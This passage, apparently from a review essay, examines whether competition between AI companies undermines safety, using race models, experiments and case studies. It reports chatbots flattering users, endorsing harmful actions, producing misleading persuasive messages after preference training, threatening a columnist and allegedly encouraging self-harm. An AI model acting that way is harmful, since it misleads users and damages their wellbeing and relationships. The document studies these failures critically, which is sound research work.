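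These figures are illustrative assumptions and results that follow from them. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half of their computing power on research. This choice guaranteed that commercial rivalry would explain much of the speed. The paper shows how strong rivalry would have to be to produce such a race, but it has no evidence that rivalry is that strong. In the model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no contest, however strong, can make labs race at the assumed pace.

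The model is more useful for comparing policies. If one lab cut its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals would slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry would get 27 percent of the safety benefit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful and expect a convincing commitment by one firm to slow its rivals. In Gan's model, the response depends on the size of the prize. Rivals may speed up if one lab takes a small step.

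In Gan's model, devoting more computing power to safety helps less than it seems to, because labs respond by racing faster. When the share for safety rises from 5 to 25 percent at every lab, capability research rises from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Gan concludes that the White House accord on AI safety would not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed.

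Open publication works much better in theory. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each lab's research would advance them all. They would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late, keep some work private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

### Do chatbots compete in a race?

These models describe rivals competing for a single, potentially world-changing prize, so several of their assumptions are a poor fit for selling chatbots.

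Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who write mainly about rivalry between states, count AI development as a race only if the winner could dominate everyone else. Otherwise, the losers can catch up. Countries compete over economic output, for example, but they are not in a race because there is no point at which one of them has won. The chatbot market looks more like this kind of competition, since the lead in capability has passed between companies many times and those that lost it are still in business.

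Losing should matter less to companies that get another chance. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, this means lower enmity and more safety. A leader ahead by 0.1 would take no risk if its rival's enmity were 0.1 or less. Anthropic gets most of its sales from recent models, which suggests that customers reconsider with each new model, giving losers another chance. But it also means that a company that misses a round quickly loses income.

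The models also assume that a disaster ends every firm's profits. But a chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms the patient and perhaps its developer, while a rival loses little and may even gain customers. The developer therefore has more reason to avoid the fault than it would in Gan's model, where each lab bears only a third of the cost of the danger it creates. If nobody can make the company pay for harm to outsiders, that harm costs neither the company nor its rivals anything.

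Gan's model excludes customer revenue from the labs' payoff, which comes only at the end. This simplification is reasonable for studying a race to AGI, but it omits the sales that chatbot companies compete for.

The competition to sell chatbots overlaps with the race to reach AGI, since the same companies take part in both. Selling chatbots brings in money for the next model, and a company's best internal model can help its programmers build it faster. A company might therefore release a chatbot early because it wants to reach AGI first, even if the chatbot market alone gave it no reason to hurry.

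### When an early launch pays

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) offers a better model for chatbots. Two companies each decide whether to launch a product now or test it first and launch later. Either product may be unsafe, and the two tend to share faults because they use similar technology. A company that launches now finds out whether its product is safe and can withdraw it if not. If the product is safe, the company keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives.

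The following numbers are invented to fit their set-up. There is a 20 percent chance that both products are unsafe, and otherwise both are safe. Testing always reveals whether they are safe. A safe product earns 1 in each of two periods if it has no competitor, and an unsafe one costs 4.5 in liability. Companies that launch together split both the profit and the liability, and a company that launches first keeps 70 percent of the market later. The table shows one company's expected earnings.

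| | Rival tests first | Rival launches now |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Test first | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Each company earns more by launching now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore launch and earn 0.35 each, although they would have earned 0.40 each if both had tested. The public bears a 20 percent risk that testing would have removed. A single company that owned both products would have tested them, so competition causes the early launches.

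The result depends on the advantage of being first. If the early company kept only half of the market, testing would earn 0.40 in either column and neither company would rush. Choi and colleagues think the advantage is real because an early product collects user data that can improve it, and people who have built their work around one assistant find it hard to switch. They acknowledge research suggesting that the benefit from user data may be weaker in some markets. The frequent changes of leader among language models are another reason to doubt the advantage, although a company may keep its customers after losing the lead in capability.

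Competition can also make companies too slow. If products are very similar and private tests are poor, the best way to learn whether a product is safe is to watch a rival launch one. Each company may then wait for the other to go first, even when launching at the same time would earn them more in total. In some cases between these extremes, a company launches early only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

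Their model is too reassuring about some harms because it assumes that an unsafe product is discovered within one period and that withdrawing it stops the damage. Those assumptions fit a chatbot that leaks private data, but not one that makes people dependent over several years, because the company could go on selling it long after the harm began.

### How markets can reward safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield discussed the incentives companies have to make their products safe. Customers may avoid unsafe products, courts may make companies pay for harm, and regulators may punish carelessness or keep a product off the market. They still worried that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety.

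Customer demand is the most direct of these incentives, because safety is often part of what people are buying. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and concludes that fierce competition should encourage considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident. The race models exclude this effect by assuming that every step towards safety slows a firm down and attracts no customers.

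Repeated sales strengthen this incentive through reputation. Suppose skipping a test would bring a company two extra months of sales, with a 10 percent chance of a fault that drove its customers away for 30 months. The expected loss is three months of sales, so the company runs the test. If customers came back after ten months, the expected loss would be one month and the company would skip the test. Reputation therefore gives companies the most reason to test for faults that customers notice, trace to the product and remember.

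Liability can cover harms that customers overlook, provided that it is set at the right level. Choi and colleagues show that a company's decision about when to launch matches the public interest when:

liability = total harm ÷ (1 + consumer benefit)

If a faulty product would do harm worth 10 times the company's profit, and a safe one would benefit consumers by an amount equal to that profit, the right liability for a monopolist is 5 times the profit. This is less than the total harm because the company doesn't capture all the benefits of a safe product. If liability were lower, even a monopolist would sometimes launch too early. When two companies compete, this level of liability is not enough, because each can still gain by launching before the other. Choi and colleagues see this as a reason for direct regulation, such as the European Union's AI Act.

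In the example above, a rule requiring both companies to test would raise their earnings from 0.35 to 0.40, so they might welcome it. They might also welcome a rule expensive enough to keep out a third company, which would help their profits whether or not it made anyone safer.

None of this does much about very rare, very large disasters. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, and customers can't learn from an event that has never happened. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that frontier companies are neglecting research into such risks, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous abilities. Those reports resemble the ones about OpenAI's testing times, so they add little independent support.

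Demand can also fail to reward safety because customers may like what harms them. If people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, a company that makes its chatbot more honest loses sales, and a reputation for honesty won't necessarily recover those sales. A monopolist would also be tempted to sell flattery, but if it decided not to, its customers couldn't switch to a competitor.

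## Experiments on competition and on what users reward

Race models predict that rivals will give up safety for speed, but they rely on many assumptions about how people respond to a competitor. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play such a race for money, with each person acting as a company competing for "technological supremacy". Their main analysis covers 338 people.

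### A race for £2

In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took them 1 step forward, or an unsafe move, which took them 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. If both players moved safely, they earned 1 point each, and if both moved unsafely, they earned 2 each. If only one moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6.

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2. Players who tied got 50 points each.

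The danger of unsafe moves came at the end, when a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was:

risk = maximum risk × share of the player's moves that were unsafe

The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who tied also faced this risk, but losers did not.

In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always move safely tie and earn 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright with 110.4 points but has a 6.7 percent chance of losing those points, so the expected payoff is 103. If the maximum risk is 90 percent, the expected payoff is still 99. The maximum risk therefore had little effect on the incentive to make one unsafe move against a safe rival.

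When the maximum was 10 percent, two players who always moved unsafely could expect slightly more points (61.2 each) than two who always moved safely. Unsafe play in that group was reasonable for both players and put nobody else in danger.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to influence their moves. The results supported neither prediction. Participants in both groups chose the unsafe move about 56 percent of the time, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played. After seeing the first results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent, which chose the unsafe move 64 percent of the time.

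The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people tended to play unsafely after their rival had done so. Depending on the regression, the odds of an unsafe move were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move as after a safe one. But in the preregistered regression, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed statistical significance.

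The evidence that falling behind leads players to move unsafely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to an unsafe move, but the difference was significant in only one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113, with the usual cut-off at 0.05). Among players who had just moved unsafely, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution against reading these patterns as cause and effect, because every choice depends on the whole race up to that point.

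They also built a mathematical model in which players copy strategies that earn more. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Humans Are More Diverse* and report that its main settings predict unsafe play of 99, 98 and 2 percent as the maximum risk rises. The participants' figures were 64, 56 and 56 percent. The model fits best when its players hardly respond to their earnings, but at that setting it explains little about why participants chose as they did.

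### Everyone had a rival

The researchers varied the risk, but every participant had a rival. To find out whether competition made people play less safely, they would have needed a second group playing alone, perhaps for a fixed prize at a fixed distance. People in that group might also have chosen the unsafe move more than half the time, since it was faster and paid more. The paper recommends that policy focus on reducing competitive pressure, but the experiment can't show that less pressure would have led to safer play.

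Earlier experiments on contests partly support the idea. Fernández Domingos and Han cite studies in which people took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took nearly everything, though the effect depended on the details of the contest.

This game also differs greatly from the situation of an AI company. An unsafe move endangered only the player who made it, while a faulty chatbot can hurt its users. Participants had two minutes for each decision and could earn a bonus of at most £5. A company has months to decide on a launch, and lawyers and a reputation to consider, but it also has far more to gain by winning.

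Pham and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people.

These results are weak evidence about companies, because the models had nothing at stake and their choices depended heavily on the prompt. When the team described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models may also have misunderstood the game. The one small model whose understanding the team tested in detail recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

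### Training models to win an audience

Training a product on what customers like can also make it more harmful, even if the company doesn't cut any tests. El and Zou (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who used the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off.

El and Zou trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

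For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then simulated an audience of twenty different characters, each of whom commented on both messages and chose one. El and Zou trained the writing model on the message that the majority preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

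They then had each trained model compete with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training had not made the model more persuasive.

| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
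|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, but Llama's social media posts became more accurate with training. One sales pitch from a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A trained model's post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

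The changes look larger in the paper's abstract, which gives them as percentages of low starting rates. The "188.6%" rise in disinformation on social media was an increase from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen. The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent gain in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but these came from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised deceptive marketing by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches.

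Some of the changes could be due to chance. After training, about 13 of Qwen's 1,024 sales pitches were misleading, up from 9. When GPT-4o checked the original model's pitches three times, it flagged between 7 and 11 each time. The social media result for Qwen is much too large to be due to chance.

El and Zou also found that populist rhetoric rose from 27 to 30 percent of Qwen's campaign statements and from 23 to 25 percent of Llama's. They treat such rhetoric as a harm because it can oversimplify issues and divide people, though others might consider it ordinary campaigning.

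### How far a simulated audience can be trusted

El and Zou repeated the experiment, but had GPT-4o mini imitate an audience described by age, sex, education, income and location instead of by life stories. The trained models again won more often, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased. But election disinformation did not change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour, which had become more common with the first audience, became slightly less common. Which harms appear therefore depends partly on the simulated audience.

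El and Zou also tested the sales pitches on people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent), participants said the trained Llama model's description would make them more likely to buy the product. The win rate with simulated customers was almost the same, so the simulation predicted people's tastes well for this task. They report no such test for elections or social media.

But none of these people received a watch case, found that it wasn't silicone and left a bad review. The experiment has no returns, reviews or lawsuits, which are the main ways a market would correct a dishonest seller. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims, which would reduce the incentive to make them.

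El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones, so some of the increase in misleading messages could come from the extra training itself, regardless of which messages they used. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would have separated the effect of extra training from the effect of message choice.

El and Zou describe their results as a danger of market competition, but the training doesn't require a rival company. The same model wrote both messages that the audience chose between, so a monopolist could train on its customers' preferences in the same way.

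Companies can also block such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on campaign messages through OpenAI's paid service, the system rejected the job. They found no comparable block on training for sales or social media.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 11,587 questions and statements about things people had done or were considering.

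On ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's behaviour 39 percent of the time. The paper reports that the models' average was 48 percent higher, apparently meaning percentage points. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 percent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 percent of a set of plainly harmful actions, such as lying about when a document was sent.

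In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it was all right to have left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

These percentages exclude answers that took no clear side, which were the majority. The median model took an explicit position on 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions. The Reddit comparison also exaggerates the difference between models and people, because it used only posts that readers had condemned, which set the human rate at zero. Even so, a model that defends half of the people in those posts is more lenient than the readers were.

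### What flattery does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. They randomly assigned participants to receive either flattering replies, which supported what the person had done, or replies that didn't. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from Reddit and read a single reply. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

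The table shows how people who got flattering replies differed from those who got the other kind.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
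| Real dispute, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the setting closest to how people use chatbots. There, flattery raised participants' belief that they were right by about one point on a seven-point scale and lowered their willingness to apologise or make changes by half a point. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly affected these outcomes. Labelling chatbots as AI would therefore probably not protect users.

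Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies as better, trusted their source more and were more inclined to use it again. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), covers two of the three experiments and reports that people rated the quality of flattering replies 9 percent higher in both.

This is good evidence that people like a trait that can harm their relationships, because random assignment rules out the possibility that flattering chatbots attract more satisfied users. It is weaker evidence about what people would do as customers. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between a flattering chatbot and an honest one. Participants said they would come back, but the researchers did not observe whether they did. An honest company might lose many customers or almost none because of a 9 percent difference in ratings.

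The experiments were also too short to show whether a person who follows a chatbot's advice for a year and keeps falling out with friends would come to trust it less, or would never connect the advice with the quarrels.

### Rivalry or customer preference

The experiments give stronger support to the idea that customers reward a harmful trait than to the idea that rivalry shortens safety work. Cheng and colleagues found that people who got flattery gave better ratings than people who didn't. Nobody has made the matching comparison for rivalry in the race game, where every player had a competitor. El and Zou's results also fit the first idea, since the simulated audiences' choices made the models more misleading in most cases, though usually only slightly.

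Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it keeps people using the product. Their experiments support the claim about users, but they did not study how companies respond. One likely route is training on people's ratings of answers, which can make a model more flattering even if no manager chose this. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the chatbot too flattering, so a company will sometimes reduce sycophancy even if it appeals to users.

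Rivalry could explain why a company releases a chatbot before it has finished testing. A company might also keep a harmful trait even after thorough tests because customers prefer it, whether or not the company has rivals.

Customer preference can help put companies ahead of safety research. When users enjoy a harmful behavior, they rate it highly and rarely complain, so a company that judges its chatbot by user satisfaction may never notice the harm. Finding it requires a study that measures something other than satisfaction. The first version of the study by Cheng and colleagues appeared 17 months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and the *Science* version appeared 22 months after. They used released models and recruited their own participants, so lack of access to company data probably doesn't explain much of the delay.

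## Chatbots released before their effects had been studied

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began restoring the old one. The new version flattered people so heavily that users mocked it online. OpenAI then published an account of how it had trained, tested and approved the update, so outsiders can follow the decision in unusual detail and ask whether the company knew about the harm, whether it tested for it, whether commercial considerations entered the decision, and what changed afterwards. The same questions apply to Bing's chatbot, companion apps and ChatGPT's use by people in distress.

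### The flattering update

When OpenAI updates a model by reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, is safe and appeals to users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

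An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 percent of the weight, the totals are:

honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training then favours honesty. But if the two signals have equal weight, the honest answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.75, so training favours flattery even though nobody asked for it.

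The finished update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to different users and compares their behaviour. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

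OpenAI's safety tests concentrated on harm by malicious users, and no test in the approval process measured sycophancy. The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

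OpenAI launched the ChatGPT update despite the unease of a few experts because users in the trial had liked it, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

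The restored version was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the March version the company had just restored. OpenAI kept that version to avoid losing its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

Commercial considerations entered the April decision because the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success for the product team. A spokesperson said that return visits show the product is useful, which is often true, but people also return to things that harm them. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reporters mention a rival's launch that the update had to beat, so the episode fits the experiments on user preference better than it fits a race between companies that cuts testing short.

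Afterwards OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its approval process. It promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusions, though some users found it cold.

That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees. He said that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo included a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. This is good evidence that competition influenced how OpenAI thought the chatbot should behave toward users, but it doesn't show that the company removed a safeguard to reach the goal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, according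 to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

### Sycophancy in the research literature

One researcher had already warned in 2021 of "sycophant models" that would pursue human approval above all else. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a way to measure this sycophancy in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models a short biography of a user that included the user's opinions, then asked a multiple-choice question. On questions about philosophy and about language-technology research, the largest models chose the answer that matched the user's views more than 90 percent of the time.

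In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, again mostly at Anthropic, found sycophancy in five chatbots, including one that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it. Companies use human ratings in training, and the team found that both people and the reward models trained on their ratings sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. The paper gave evidence of the danger of training on users' approval 18 months before OpenAI added the thumbs-up signal.

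Sycophancy had already been studied, but that research did not determine OpenAI's decision to release. OpenAI's guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and work on a test was under way. The company also had research projects on emotional reliance, but it had not made them part of the approval process.

An existing test might still have missed the April problem. A model can avoid echoing a user's politics in a multiple-choice question and still tell the user that a café for soggy cereal "has potential", as ChatGPT did. Sharma's test with poems and arguments more closely resembled the April problem. This research came largely from a rival company, so it is little evidence of whether universities were keeping pace.

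### Bing against Google

Microsoft's launch of a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, is clearer evidence of rivalry. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented the new Bing the next day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance". Within days the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, made threatening comments. It also told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

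Microsoft had some warning, because a user in India had complained on its support forum in November 2022 about rude replies from a test version. How hard Microsoft looked for the fault is less clear. The columnist found it in a single conversation of about two hours, and paid testers could have held one just as long, though Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the columnist that nobody could have discovered such behaviour in a laboratory. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, a limit it later relaxed.

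In April 2023 The New York Times published extracts from an internal email by Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive. He wrote that it would be a fatal error to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later, and that the first firm to launch often wins in the long run. Few published documents come closer to stating the motive that race models assume. But Schillace was urging speed, not recording a decision to drop a test. Microsoft had also taken some precaution by limiting the first release to people on a waiting list.

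In its haste, Google published promotional material for Bard that contained a mistake about a space telescope. Alphabet, its parent company, then lost about $100 billion of its market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting as much to the threat from Bing as to the mistake.

### Companions and emotional support

OpenAI had early notice that vulnerable people would confide in its models. In 2020 an app called Replika used OpenAI's technology to let people create chatbot friends, and many users fell in love with theirs. Some wrote on social media that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model with questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users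 had been foreseen.

OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. In May 2025 OpenAI nonetheless wrote that people seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT was something it "didn't see as much even a year ago". Both accounts can be true, since Replika was another company's product with far fewer users. But OpenAI could have expected the same pattern once it had a popular chatbot of its own.

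| Date | What reached users | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Use of Replika booms | OpenAI staff test the model's answers about suicide and eating disorders |
| September 2022 | Character.AI opens to the public | |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o and demonstrates a more humanlike voice | |
| Autumn 2024 | | OpenAI and MIT run their first study of users' emotional wellbeing |
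| March 2025 | | OpenAI and MIT publish the results |
| October 2025 | | OpenAI estimates how many users show signs of distress |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | |

More than two years passed between the release of ChatGPT and the first results from OpenAI and MIT on how it affects users. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and asked 981 recruits to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The humanlike voice made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. MIT Media Lab cautions that this is a correlation, since heavy use may make people lonelier or lonely people may use chatbots more. People who saw the chatbot as a friend were also more likely to experience negative effects.

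OpenAI later analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, the equivalent of 560,000 people. Another 0.15 percent, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some would have been ill anyway. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The timing alone does not prove that ChatGPT caused these crises.

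Posts about emotional attachment and mental health support on Reddit's ChatGPT forum began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers who analyzed the posts in 2026 concluded that their method could have detected the increase by October 2024. The posts were public, so lack of access to company data does not explain why nobody outside OpenAI raised the alarm then.

In October 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o had. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. This matters because the people in the reported cases often talked to ChatGPT for hours a day.

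### Chatbots built for therapy

Researchers have studied purpose-built therapy chatbots for longer than general-purpose ones, and tested them more carefully. In a 2017 trial, 70 students and other young adults received either Woebot, a chatbot with scripted exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, or an electronic book about depression. After two weeks the Woebot group had fewer symptoms of depression. In March 2025 a team at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, which generates its own replies as ChatGPT does. Of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, about half used Therabot for four weeks and the rest waited. Among users with depression, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51 percent, more than in the waiting group.

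These results don't apply to ChatGPT or Character.AI. The Dartmouth team had worked on Therabot for years, and its staff watched the conversations and could step in. Comparing users with people on a waiting list also tends to make a treatment look more effective, since those who wait get no attention. A death after months of talking to a general chatbot is likewise weak evidence about Therabot.

The market did not reward companies for being more careful. Woebot's maker closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of getting approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. General chatbots did not need this approval because their makers did not sell them as treatment. Character.AI meanwhile hosted characters that posed as therapists and psychologists, according to Alaska Native News' *Acting Attorney General Cori Mills Helps Secure Privacy Protections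 in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Character.AI in court

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that the company failed to notify her or offer him help when he expressed suicidal thoughts to its chatbots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

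Her lawyers also cited what the founders had said about the launch. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built a chatbot at Google, which would not release it, and they left to start Character.AI. Shazeer later said in an interview that large companies saw too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. On this account, a smaller firm with less reputation to lose released the kind of product Google had held back. The interview shows that the founders wanted to move fast, but not which tests they skipped, if any.

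Character.AI has said it takes safety seriously. In November 2025 it barred minors from open-ended conversations with its characters, about three years after opening to the public. In 2026 it and Google agreed to settle several families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to her son's death.

The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Forty state attorneys general then alleged that it had marketed its chatbots to children despite knowing they posed serious risks, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512* (2026). Liability seems to have hurt the business, but only after millions of children had used the product. Alaska's acting attorney general warned that a buyer could reverse the limits for minors because they are voluntary.

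Character.AI planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to registered minors, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale, and the court appointed an ombudsman to recommend safeguards. The company was prepared to sell all of these records to a commercial buyer, while academics have long asked for limited, confidential access to such data.

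### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to meet that date.

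If the Raines prove the second allegation, it will be direct evidence that rivalry shortened a test. For now it adds little to the press reports about GPT-4o's testing, which may be where their lawyers got it. Internal messages or sworn testimony could independently support it if the case proceeds far enough to produce them.

OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT had contributed to the harm, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. That reply concerns the cause of his death and does not address the launch date. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, which is more useful for judging what its tests had covered.

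Lawyers for the family of a teenager who died by suicide point out that OpenAI used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy who died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly coached her off her medication, make a similar argument about medical advice. OpenAI may have protected itself first against the plaintiffs it feared most, but it is also much easier to recognise a request for song lyrics than to judge whether a teenager asking about suicide is in danger or writing a story.

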